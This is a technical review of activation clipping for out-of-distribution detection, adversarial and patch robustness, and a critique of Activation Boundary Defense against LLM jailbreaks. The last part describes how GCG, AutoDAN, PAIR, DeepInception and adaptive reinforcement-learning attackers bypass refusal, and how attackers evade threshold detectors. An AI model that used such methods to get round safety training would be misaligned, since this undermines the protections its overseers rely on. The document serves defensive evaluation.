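| MSP, no clipping | 76.26% | 77.40% | 80.89% | 80.31% |
| Energy, no clipping | 81.01% | 67.65% | 75.95% | 78.42% |
| ReAct | 86.54% | 76.86% | 85.10% | 77.18% |
| VRA | 88.58% | 35.66% | 20.34% | 18.73% |
| ASH-S | 90.25% | 18.52% | 18.26% | 33.91% |

The methods that beat ReAct on ResNet-50 do far worse than guessing on the other three networks. ASH-S has an AUROC of 18%, which means it scores the unfamiliar image above the familiar one in 82% of pairs.

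*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) traces the failure of rescaling to negative activations. ReLU leaves no negative activations, so r, the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest, is always at least 1. For activations of (3, 1, −2, −3), the total is −1 and the two largest add up to 4, so r is −0.25 and the factor exp(r) shrinks the values it should enlarge. *CORE* (2026) adds that ASH relies on most activations being near zero, while the normalization in transformers spreads the signal over all of them, so pruning discards useful information. VRA probably fails for a similar reason, since it sets every negative activation to zero.

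Clipping only the high values is less fragile. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, ReAct improved on the plain energy score in all five networks trained on the full ImageNet, by 3 points of AUROC in ResNet-50 and by 21 in a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. But the energy score is weak on its own in many newer networks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on ViT-B-16, ReAct raised AUROC by 9 points but still scored slightly below MSP, which needs no clipping limits.

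How the engineer sets the limit can matter as much as the design. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet-101, Xu and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 26.45% for ReAct, about the same as without clipping. Zhao and colleagues measured 82.00% for the same design, compared with 31.72% without clipping. Their sets of unfamiliar images differed somewhat, but the energy score without clipping did almost equally well in both studies, so that difference can't explain the gap, and an unsuitable limit is a more likely cause.

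In *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)*, Feng, Chao and colleagues (2024) added ReAct to EVA-CLIP, a transformer with about a billion parameters. AUROC rose from 76% to 79%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 63% and accuracy fell from 87% to 86%. They chose a limit of −0.77 after several experiments, so every positive activation became negative. This is a much larger change than trimming a few peaks, and a limit found by trial and error on one task may not suit another.

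Guglielmo and Masana's own method, RAS, needs no clipping limit. It sorts the activations of each familiar image by size and averages the sorted lists into a standard profile. It then replaces a new image's largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. With a profile of (2, 1, 0.5), activations of (0.3, 9, 0.4) become (0.5, 2, 1). RAS raised AUROC from ReAct's 79.12% to 81.48% in ViT-B/16 and from 80.85% to 84.86% in the large ConvNeXt, but was slightly worse than ReAct in ResNet-50. Raising low values and lowering high ones each helped, so clipping only the high values misses some of the gain.

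### Monitors that raise an alarm

The ranges that the *Outside the Box* monitor stores for a class form a box with one dimension per neuron. A single value outside the box triggers the monitor, whereas ReAct adds up evidence from all neurons, so one unusual value may not change its result. The monitor also detects unusually low values, which ReAct does not.

One box per class can include large regions that no training image reached. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits, and people write 7 with or without a crossbar. When there is a crossbar, one neuron's activation lies between 0 and 0.2 and another's between 0.8 and 1. Without one, the ranges are reversed. A single box has to cover 0 to 1 for both neurons, so it accepts (0.5, 0.5), although no 7 in the training data came close to that point. Two small boxes, one for each way of writing 7, reject that point and cover only 8% of the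 area.

Henzinger and colleagues sort the activations of each class's correctly classified training images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. They stop adding clusters when another one would not make them much tighter. The monitor accepts an answer if the activations fall inside any of the boxes for the predicted class. If it watches several layers, the activations at every layer must pass this test.

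Smaller boxes also cause more false alarms, because fewer images determine each box. A box over 40 neurons has 80 limits, an upper and a lower one for each neuron. With 6,000 training images per class, the formula m/(n + 1) predicts about one crossing per 75 new images. Splitting the class into three equal clusters leaves 2,000 images per box and raises the rate to roughly one per 25. For German traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms.

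They also tried a more exact shape, which adds diagonal limits for every pair of neurons. Boxes in four layers caught more unknown digits than this shape did in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes over more complex shapes, partly because they take little memory to store and little computation to check.

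These experiments used small networks, with 40 or 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. ResNet-50's second-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons, and ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class. With one box per class, an ordinary new image would exceed 1.7 upper limits on average, and splitting the classes into clusters would raise that number. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first crossing would probably flag a large share of ordinary images, unless the engineer enlarged the boxes considerably or required several neurons to leave their ranges at once.

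## Whether clipping stops adversarial images

Clipping does little against an attacker who changes every pixel of an image slightly, because the resulting activations usually stay within their normal range. It works better against stickers and other patches, which cover a small part of the image and tend to produce very large activations there. In some specially built networks, clipping makes it possible to prove that no patch of a given size can change the answer.

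### Bounded ReLU

Zantedeschi and colleagues gave ReLU a ceiling t, which they set to 1, and trained networks with the ceiling in place, so the weights could adapt to it. They compared two limits on how far a change in the input can move the output. For a network F, an input x and a change Δx, ordinary ReLU gives

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ M‖Δx‖

where the bars stand for the length of a vector and M is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can amplify a change. Bounded ReLU gives

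‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖

where **1** is a vector of ones with one entry per output. The second limit doesn't depend on the weights, which can make M enormous in a deep network.

The second limit doesn't depend on the size of the change either, so it is nearly useless against small changes. With ten outputs and t = 1, the limit is √10, or about 3.16, which is the distance from ten zeros to ten ones. A change within that distance can turn any answer into any other. An undefended classifier already has a similar limit, because its final probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and attackers still fool it easily. Only the first limit shrinks as Δx shrinks, and for given weights the ceiling doesn't change that limit.

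Zantedeschi and colleagues got mixed results in their experiments, which mostly used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount ε, choosing the direction calculated to increase the network's error. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε at a tenth of the brightness range, bounded ReLU raised a plain convolutional network's accuracy on the attacked images from 73.88% to 87.74%. In a network with a shortcut between layers (a ResNet), it lowered accuracy from 61.88% to 58.51%.

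The full defense also added random noise to the training images, and most of the benefit came from the noise. In a white-box test, noise training raised accuracy from 52.07% to 73.96%, but adding bounded ReLU lowered it to 69.56%. Bounded ReLU did slightly increase the average change needed to fool the network, from 0.440 to 0.471 times the length of the image vector. On CIFAR-10, with attack images computed on a different network, accuracy was 59.96% with noise alone and 55.65% with both.

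Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defense from its description and attacked it with a stronger method. Their program searches for an image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c × max(highest other logit − target logit, 0)

The first term keeps the change small. The second stays positive until the class the attacker wants has the highest logit. The program searches for a suitable weight c. The attack succeeded on every image without being adjusted for the defense. The table gives the average size of the change over 1,000 test images.

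| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary ReLU, noise training | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Bounded ReLU, noise training | 2.58 | 0.67 |

With bounded ReLU alone, the attacker had to change the image 4% to 5% more, a difference nobody would notice. Zantedeschi and colleagues had earlier reported 98.03% accuracy on MNIST against the same attack with the full defense. But they computed the attack images on an undefended ResNet, so the attacker in their test knew nothing about the defended network.

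### Why small changes stay within the limits

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each pixel by 8/255 of the brightness range, a common allowance in research. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the neuron's sum moves by

1,000 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.31

If the neuron ranged from 0 to 6 during profiling, clipping at 6 affects an increase of 0.31 only when the original value was above 5.69. A value of 2 becomes 2.31, which is still within the range, so clipping leaves it unchanged.

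Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.01. By choosing the sign of each change, the attacker moves the sum about thirty times as far, which still leaves it well within the clipping limit. If 1,000 such neurons feed a class score through weights of 0.01 and each shifts by 0.31 in the useful direction, the score moves by 3.1. A single image can't push every neuron in its ideal direction, so the real shift is smaller, but a shift of 1 is enough to change the predicted class if the top two scores are less than 1 apart. In contrast, a bit flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 puts the value far outside the limit.

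An engineer could lower the ceiling until it catches such shifts, but it would then also clip a large share of ordinary values. In *JumpReLU*, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) instead set small positive activations to zero and left large ones unchanged. In a network already trained on adversarial images, this raised accuracy under attack from 60.43% to 70.25%, but the attacker computed the images on the ordinary ReLU version. Another attack, DeepFool, needed roughly three to seven times as much noise against the modified networks but still fooled them almost every time.

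### Unseen combinations inside the box

Clipping limits each neuron separately, so, like a monitor's boxes, it lets through unfamiliar combinations of values, and an attacker can search for them. Suppose two neurons respond to similar shapes. Each ranges from 0 to 6 on ordinary images, but they never differ by more than 0.5. The limits form a square with an area of 36, while the ordinary values all lie in a diagonal band with an area of 36 − 5.5² = 5.75. No profiling image produced any of the combinations in the other 84% of the square. If an attacker moves the neurons from (3, 3) to (1, 5), the combination is very unusual, but clipping leaves it unchanged because both values are still between 0 and 6.

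The share of the box that familiar combinations fill shrinks quickly as neurons are added. With ten independent pairs like this one, it is 0.16¹⁰, or about one part in 90 million.

A limit on the difference between the two neurons would catch (1, 5). Henzinger and colleagues tested a monitor with diagonal limits, which do this for every pair of neurons. A limit along one direction of a language model's residual stream similarly constrains thousands of coordinates at once. Each limit removes part of the unfamiliar region, but an attacker can still use the rest. The attacker can also use the band itself, because ordinary images of different classes may lie close together there.

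### Bounding the scores before the softmax

Limits can also apply to the logits. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) found, in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, that applying tanh, the obvious bounded function, before the softmax does not help. Bounding the logits had seemed like an easy defense because researchers had noticed that networks with small logits tend to resist attacks better.

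This happens because the usual training loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises above the others. Tanh keeps the logits from exceeding 1, but the loss still falls a little whenever the value entering tanh grows. Training therefore drives that value toward infinity, and the layers before tanh remain as sensitive to small changes as they were without it. In the experiments, networks with small logits but large values entering tanh were still vulnerable.

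Kanai and colleagues replaced tanh with a function that has a peak. In an equivalent form, it is

g(z) = tanh(z/2) + 2zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

It reaches about 1.20 at z = 2.4 and then falls back toward 1, so pushing z beyond 2.4 has no benefit in training. A fixed factor scales the result before the softmax. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Adversarial training means training the network on adversarial images generated along the way. SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and Square Attack uses random search with up to 5,000 tries.

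| Training | Under SPSA | Under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, bounded logits | 23.4% | 31.7% |
| Adversarial | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Adversarial, bounded logits | 58.7% | 53.8% |

Bounding the logits helps a great deal compared with no defense, but much less than adversarial training does, and adding it to adversarial training helps little. Each figure comes from a single training run with settings tuned to that attack, so differences of one or two points mean little.

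The bound also seems to work by changing what the network learns. A measure of how strongly a layer can amplify a change, averaged over the convolutional layers, fell from 19.6 to 11.2 with ordinary training and from 17.1 to 4.4 with adversarial training. When the scale factor was trainable, it grew, the amplification stayed high, and the benefit disappeared. Clipping the logits of a finished network would leave its weights unchanged, so these results are no reason to expect the same gain from it.

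### When clipping gives a guarantee

In a patch attack, the attacker changes a small region of the image by any amount, for instance by putting a sticker on a stop sign. In an ordinary network, even a small patch can affect most of the final calculation. In ResNet-50, for example, each value in the last convolutional layer depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole image. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found in *PatchGuard* that a patch covering 3% of the pixels made the network misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet images.

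BagNet is a network designed to process an image in small regions only. One version computes a set of class scores from each window of 17 × 17 pixels and averages them over 26 × 26 = 676 windows. A patch p pixels wide touches at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ windows in each direction, where r is the window's width, s is the spacing between windows and the brackets mean rounding up. A patch covering 1% of an image 224 pixels wide is about 22 pixels wide, so with r = 17 and s = 8 it touches at most 5 × 5 = 25 of the 676 windows.

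That alone doesn't protect the network, because one window with a huge score can outweigh the other 675. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces every local score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), a smooth form of clipping that keeps each score between −1 and 1 and leads to a proof.

Let k be the number of windows that the patch touches. Let S be the sum of the untouched scores for the correct class, and R the same sum for a rival class. The attacker controls only the k touched windows. At worst, each of them gives the correct class −1 and the rival 1, so

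lead after the attack > (S − k) − (R + k) = S − R − 2k

If S − R is at least 2k for every rival and every patch position, no patch of that size can change the answer. For a 1% patch, the correct class must lead every rival by at least 50 across the untouched windows.

The factor of 2 is correct only if the lead is calculated from untouched windows alone. The touched windows may have contributed up to 2k to the original lead, and the attacker can change that to −2k. The required lead over all windows of the clean image is therefore 4k, or 100 in this example. With clipping limits low and high, the two required leads are k(high − low) for untouched windows and 2k(high − low) for all windows.

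The guarantee doesn't extend to small changes across the whole image. Such changes touch every window, so k is 676, and by the same formula the attacker's maximum influence equals the largest possible lead.

### Removing suspicious scores instead of clipping them

PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues' defense, also uses BagNet but removes the attacker's scores. It first sets negative local scores to zero. Then, for each class, it finds the block of windows with the highest total score and leaves that block out of the sum. The block is large enough to cover all the windows a patch can touch at once.

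Suppose a rival class has a total of R from the windows the patch doesn't touch, and the attacker adds e from the windows it does. PatchGuard removes the block with the highest total, which is at least e, so the rival ends up with at most R, whereas under clipped BagNet it could gain k. The correct class may lose the evidence from the touched windows and then also lose a block that the patch didn't touch. The answer is safe if the correct class still wins after both losses for every possible patch position.

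The next table shows the share of test images that each method classifies correctly, with proof that no patch of the stated size can change the answer. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes.

| Patch size | Clipped BagNet, ImageNette | PatchGuard, ImageNette | Clipped BagNet, ImageNet | PatchGuard, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pixels | 74.6% | 89.0% | 13.4% | 32.3% |
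| 2% | 60.9% | 86.7% | 7.1% | 26.0% |
| 3% | 45.9% | 83.0% | 3.1% | 19.7% |

Part of PatchGuard's advantage comes from training, since Xiang and colleagues trained their networks to make the proof succeed more often, while clipped BagNet used ordinary training. Both methods lose accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, clipped BagNet was 49.5% accurate and PatchGuard about 55%, compared with 76.1% for an undefended ResNet-50. Most of that loss comes from the small windows, since BagNet reached only 56.5% without a defense.

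Tighter limits reduce accuracy further. On ImageNette, clipping local scores to between 0 and 5 lowered BagNet's accuracy from 95.9% to 87.9%, but ResNet-50's only from 99.6% to 99.0%. With 9-pixel windows, BagNet's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 73.8%. When each window shows very little of the image, only a few show enough to identify the object, and clipping reduces the high scores that let those few outweigh the rest.

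Clipping has an advantage over removal when an image contains several separate patches. PatchGuard removes a single block, so it offers limited protection in that case, while the clipping proof depends only on how many windows the patches touch in total. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defense against patches that hide objects from a detector, uses clipping for this step.

### Clipping feature norms in ordinary networks

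Such a proof isn't possible for an ordinary convolutional network, but clipping can still make patches less effective. A universal patch works on almost any image and in almost any position. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that these patches produce unusually long activation vectors (ones with large norms) at the patch's position. They attribute this to the final averaging step, where the few vectors the patch strongly affects have to be long enough to outweigh all the others.

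In ResNet-50, they compared the change at the patch with the average length elsewhere. The ratio grew from 1.05 at the end of the first block of layers to 3.39 at the end of the last. They estimated that a successful patch needs a ratio of at least 2.2 in the last block, based on the size of the region that each position mainly responds to. The ratio was at least that high in 99.2% of the attacked images.

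Their method shortens any vector that is longer than α times the average length in the same image, and keeps its direction:

new vector = (f/‖f‖) × min(‖f‖, α × average length)

For example, suppose there are 49 positions. At 40 of them, vectors of length 1 point toward the right class, and at the 9 under the patch, vectors of length 5 point toward the wrong one. Without clipping, the wrong class wins by 45 to 40. The patch's long vectors raise the average length to 1.73, which raises the limit to 1.91 with α = 1.1. Even with this higher limit, the nine clipped vectors contribute only about 17, so the right class wins.

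This step followed every block of the network, and the attacker designed patches against the clipped version. With patches covering 5% of the image, clipping raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.3% to 59.6% and Inception-V3's from 0.4% to 59.6%. ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. Clipping added about 5% more arithmetic. The attacker knew about the defense in both cases, but these results are far better than those for bounded ReLU. Bounded ReLU was tested against changes to the whole image, which can work without the large activations that a patch needs.

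Clipping works less well against some patches, as the explanation for why it works would suggest. When Yu and colleagues let the attacker design a separate patch for each image, accuracy with α = 1.0 fell from 58.3% to 50.6%. With a patch four times as wide as it was high, accuracy fell to 55.4%, because the patch affected more positions. A better attack might lower accuracy further. Combining clipping with adversarial training worked best on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack rose from 54.7% with clipping alone to 68.0% with both.

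### Raising an alarm when activations are too high

*The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a way to detect adversarial images. The engineer records the largest activation in each layer for every training image and chooses a threshold from those values. Further training then penalizes activations above the threshold, so that ordinary images stop producing them. In use, the detector flags an input as adversarial if any activation exceeds the threshold.

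With ordinary profiling, a threshold well below the recorded maximum would normally cause many false alarms. The extra training avoids this by teaching the network to keep its activations below the threshold. An attack computed without knowledge of the thresholds isn't constrained to stay below them. *Sitatapatra* (2019) extends the idea by penalizing and checking a polynomial of the activations instead of their size. Networks trained with different polynomials also have different weights, which makes it harder to reuse an attack from one on another.

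Both methods assume that adversarial images excite neurons more strongly than clean ones do. That may hold for attacks that ignore the detector, but an attacker who knows the thresholds can add a penalty to the search:

sum over monitored activations of max(activation − threshold, 0)

This term is zero as long as an image would set off no alarm, so the search looks for images that fool the classifier without being detected. Carlini and Wagner used a penalty of the same form against MagNet, a defense that combines detectors with networks that clean up the image. They didn't know the defender's exact networks, so they trained 32 of their own and searched for images that passed all of them. These images fooled the real defense 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Keeping thresholds secret may therefore offer little protection if an attacker can train a similar network.

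A threshold detector could avoid this problem only with a proof that every change up to some size either leaves the answer correct or triggers the detector. Wide limits make that hard to prove. In the single-neuron calculation, a shift of 0.31 would have to cross a threshold before it could change the answer for the proof to hold.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

Tests that use attacks designed for undefended networks have repeatedly overstated how well defenses work. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten published detectors they examined by changing the function that the attack minimizes. Yu and colleagues found the same problem with a patch defense that smooths suspicious parts of the image. Once the attack took the smoothing into account, ResNet-50 classified at most 1% of attacked images correctly.

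Clipping can make an attack program fail even where adversarial images exist, so a low success rate may not mean that the network is robust. If an activation is 8 and the limit is 6, changing it to 7.9 has no effect on the output. The gradient through that activation is therefore zero, which gives the program no information about how to change the image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) identifies unhelpful gradients as a common reason why defenses appear to resist attacks that improve an image step by step.

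There are two ways to check how much of a clipped network's apparent robustness comes from poor gradients. One is to run the network with the clip in place but calculate the gradient as if it were absent, or with a smooth function in its place. Kanai and colleagues did this by computing attacks on a copy of their network that used tanh instead of their own function. Against the network without adversarial training, these attacks worked better than direct ones when pixels could change by more than 10/255, so part of its apparent robustness to large changes came from poor gradients. They did not work better for smaller changes or against the adversarially trained network. The other way is to use an attack that needs no gradients, such as random search.

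A test of any clipping defense should use an attacker who knows the limits, accounts for the clip when computing the attack, and tries at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. It should also report how much the attacker had to change the images, since a defense that fails on every image may still force the changes to be visible. Bounded ReLU failed to stop the attacks and did not force visible changes either.

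### Bounded activations in recent work

Adversarial training became the standard defense, and in 2021 the top defenses on RobustBench, a public ranking, all used it. Activation functions now play a supporting part in it. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) varied the shape of the activation function and measured how well networks resisted weak attacks. The shape for negative inputs and near zero affected robustness, but the shape for positive inputs, where a ceiling would act, showed no clear trend. The paper did not test a hard ceiling.

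*RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also added a ceiling to adversarial training, using a smooth version of ReLU with a clipped input. The best setting clips the input to between about −1.85 and 1.85. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this function kept 51.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 49.82% for ReLU. The ReLU figure is the best of three runs, while the RCR-AF figure is the best of many settings, each run once, so some of the two-point gain may be luck.

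The experiment also didn't test the smooth function without the clip, so smoothness could account for the whole gain. Dai and colleagues had already gained 2.69 points over ReLU with a smooth function that has no ceiling, using extra training images and a larger network.

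## Limiting every coordinate to stop jailbreaks: Activation Boundary Defense

Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) pulls coordinates of the internal vectors in a few of a language model's layers toward an average value. With ABD, Llama-2 refused 92% to 100% of jailbreak prompts, depending on the attack. Vicuna, which has weaker safety training, still answered more than half of the prompts from one attack. The published tests don't include an attacker who knows about the defense.

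### The claimed safety boundary

Researchers disagreed about which layers a jailbreak affects, and Gao and colleagues blamed the small samples in earlier studies, typically about 100 prompts. They ran 32,507 prompts through the 32-layer model Vicuna-7B and recorded the vector of 4,096 numbers at the last token of each prompt. The prompts consisted of 20,000 harmless instructions, 8,556 harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreak prompts from seven attack methods.

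They concluded that the activation vectors of harmful requests cluster inside a "safety boundary", where the model detects these requests and refuses. Jailbreaks move the vector out of this region, and the model answers. The shift begins in the first layers and is strongest in the low and middle ones.

Part of the evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps made with multidimensional scaling, which places prompts so that distances on the map match distances between the original vectors as closely as possible. Groups that overlap on such a map can still be separated by a linear boundary in the original space, so the overlap of harmful and harmless prompts on most of the maps doesn't establish Gao and colleagues' conclusion that no such boundary exists. If harmful prompts lay on one sheet of paper and harmless prompts on another sheet below it, the two groups would overlap completely when seen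 from above, but a flat plane between the sheets would separate them perfectly. Training a linear classifier on the full vectors and testing it on new prompts would show more directly whether a linear boundary separates them.

Separation on a map is better evidence of a real difference, but it doesn't identify the cause. Jailbreak prompts are often longer than plain requests and may contain role-play or strings of odd characters, so they could appear in a different region for reasons unrelated to safety. The map also depends on the sample and the method. With 60 prompts of each type, a map of layer 14 showed jailbreaks between the harmful and harmless groups. With 500, a t-SNE map showed them clustered on the harmful side, which fits poorly with the idea that they leave the harmful region, though t-SNE distorts large distances.

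A measurement in all 4,096 dimensions gives stronger support. In each layer, Gao and colleagues drew a ball around 80% of the harmful vectors and found that it contained fewer than 40% of the jailbreak vectors. They don't report how many harmless prompts fall inside the ball, so the ball may not be specific to harmful prompts.

### The random-shift test

To test whether leaving the region causes the model to answer, the researchers took harmful requests that Vicuna normally refuses and shifted the vector in one layer:

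a → a + r × û

where û is a random direction of length 1 and r is the distance. With no shift, the model refused more than 99% of the requests. The rate fell as r grew, with a sharp drop between 10 and 20 in the first layer. In deeper layers the sharpest drop came at larger distances, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a wider boundary. But vectors usually grow longer from layer to layer as each layer adds to the residual stream, so the same shift is proportionally smaller in deep layers.

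The test shows that a large enough shift can disable refusal, but refusal doesn't decline steadily with distance. Asked for a script to exploit software flaws, the model refused at a distance of 5, complied at 30, refused again at 80 and began a slide presentation at 100. The scoring also counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, so a shift that only garbles the model's language lowers the score too.

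ABD also assumes that a vector outside the boundary has at least one coordinate outside its regular range. A random shift of length r changes each of 4,096 coordinates by about r/64, so a shift of length 20 changes each one by about 0.3. Whether that takes a coordinate outside its range depends on how widely values in the layer normally vary. Limits on single coordinates also miss unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values, as they do with adversarial images.

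### How ABD changes a coordinate

ABD replaces a coordinate x with

x′ = α × tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average value in that layer and α is the greatest distance from μ that the result can reach. Near the average, tanh(u) is almost equal to u, so the function multiplies small deviations by αβ. It leaves them nearly unchanged only if αβ = 1.

The table shows the effect when μ is 0.

| Original value | α = 2, β = 0.5 | α = 0.5, β = 2 | α = 1, β = 0.5 |
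|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.381 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.482 | 0.462 |
| 5 | 1.973 | 0.500 | 0.987 |

When αβ = 1, increasing β narrows the region that the function leaves unchanged, although Gao and colleagues state that increasing β widens it. The function shrinks a deviation d by a fraction of about β²d²/3, so the change stays below 1% only up to d ≈ 0.17/β, which is 0.35 for β = 0.5 and 0.087 for β = 2. If α stays fixed instead, raising β towards 1/α brings the function closer to leaving small deviations unchanged, and raising β above 1/α makes the function enlarge them.

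The last column of the table uses the starting values from the researchers' search for good settings. With these values, αβ is 0.5, so the function halves even the smallest deviations. The search also started with the function applied to half of the coordinates in each chosen layer. The paper doesn't give the tuned values of α and β, so it's unclear how closely the final defense resembles clipping rare outliers.

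### The source of the limits

The average μ comes from 400 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. ABD is meant to move the activations of a disguised harmful request back to where the model detects harmful requests, so that the model's safety training makes it refuse. The other uses of clipping base their limits on ordinary data and aim to remove abnormal values. In *How jailbreak attacks work and a new way to stop them* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the researchers' university, Gao acknowledges that ABD won't work well on a model without safety training.

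The formula doesn't check whether a prompt is harmful, so it also changes the vectors of harmless prompts. According to the paper, μ is a single average over all coordinates in the layer. On every prompt, the formula squeezes coordinates that normally lie far from this average, and some models have a few such coordinates with very large values.

With ABD on, all the jailbreak vectors fell inside the ball around the vectors for harmful prompts. This is weaker confirmation than it seems. Pulling coordinates toward one value draws vectors together whatever the prompt means, so the vectors for harmless prompts might end up in the ball too.

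### How the search picks layers

A program searches for the layers, the values of α and β, and the share of coordinates to change. It uses Bayesian optimization, which tries settings similar to those that have scored well so far. Each setting's score is

0.8 × (share of attacked prompts refused) + 0.2 × (share of layers left alone)

In a 32-layer model, each added layer lowers the score by 0.2/32 = 0.00625. The program usually tests a setting on 15 prompts, so one more refusal raises the score by 0.8/15 = 0.053, enough to offset eight extra layers. Useful answers to harmless questions do not raise the score.

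The search chose layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2. Gao and colleagues take this to confirm that low and middle layers matter most. However, they started the search with layers 2 and 12 switched on, so for Llama-2 it returned the same layers it started with. In Vicuna-13B, which has 40 layers, the search chose nine. The researchers count six of these as early or intermediate, including layer 29.

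The attack used for tuning also seems to have been weak. It adds one shared string of characters to all 400 requests, and the researchers optimized that string for only one step. In a separate test, Vicuna-7B refused 87.5% of prompts with shared strings even without ABD.

### Results compared with the headline figure

The main test used 50 harmful requests and four attacks. GCG adds a string of characters optimized for each request. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable prompts. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and DeepInception wraps the request in nested fictional scenes. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

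| Prompts | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B with ABD | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives an average of over 98% against various attacks, and MBZUAI repeats the figure as if it covered all four models in the study. It fits only Llama-2, which averages 98.0% over the four attacks and 98.4% with plain requests included. Vicuna-7B averages 69.5% over the four attacks. Without a defense, Vicuna-7B averaged only 12.5%, so the improvement is still large, while Llama-2 already refused 73.5% and had less room to improve.

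A larger test on Vicuna-7B used all 520 AdvBench requests and six attacks. ABD raised the average refusal rate from 44.2% to 84.3%. With ABD, the rate was at least 91% for five attacks but only 20.8% for AutoDAN. The 520 requests include the 400 used to set and tune the limits, so the test was not independent.

AutoDAN was also the hardest attack to stop on the other two models. With ABD, Vicuna-13B refused 74% of AutoDAN prompts and Qwen-1.5-0.5B refused 36%. For GCG on the Qwen model, the paper gives a refusal rate of 98.74% in the main text but 89.74% in the appendix.

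Two existing defenses did better on Vicuna-7B. SafeDecoding, which uses a tuned copy of the model to make refusals more likely, stopped 78% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the attack. Intention Analysis, which has the model identify the user's intent before answering, stopped all of them.

### Answer quality and speed

ABD barely lowered Vicuna-7B's scores on Just-Eval, a set of 1,000 varied instructions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy.

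| Defense | Average grade | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.279 | 2.291 |
| ABD | 3.332 | 2.302 |
| SafeDecoding | 3.245 | 2.239 |
| Intention Analysis | 2.686 | 4.284 |

The small rise with ABD probably means little. ABD is simpler to install than SafeDecoding because it needs no second model and no extra text, but in these results SafeDecoding gave better protection at about the same speed and quality.

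Just-Eval is a poor test of ABD's most likely side effect, which is refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. ABD moves vectors toward a region typical of harmful requests, which could easily cause such refusals, but the researchers did not measure them separately.

### How far the tests can be trusted

With 50 requests per attack, the 44% for AutoDAN has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 58%. The 50 test requests don't overlap with the 400 used for tuning, but they come from the same collection, so ABD may do worse on other kinds of harmful request. The researchers also chose the search's weight of 0.8 by comparing results on the 50 test requests, which may make the main results look slightly too good.

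An answer counted as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list, which included "Sorry", "I'm just" and "As an". An answer that apologized and then gave harmful instructions would therefore count as a success for the defense. A human or model judge that read the whole answer would avoid this error.

All four models are old and small by current standards, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The tests used only single prompts. Gao and colleagues suggest adjusting the limits during longer conversations based on how safe the earlier turns were, but did not test this.

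The ABD paper, including its appendix, reports no attack designed to get past ABD. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) shows that attacks adapted to their target can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Fixed attack templates succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 12.2% of cases, while an attacking model trained against it by reinforcement learning succeeded in 94%. After activation consistency training, which changes the model's weights, a new attacker trained against the defended model succeeded in only 1%.

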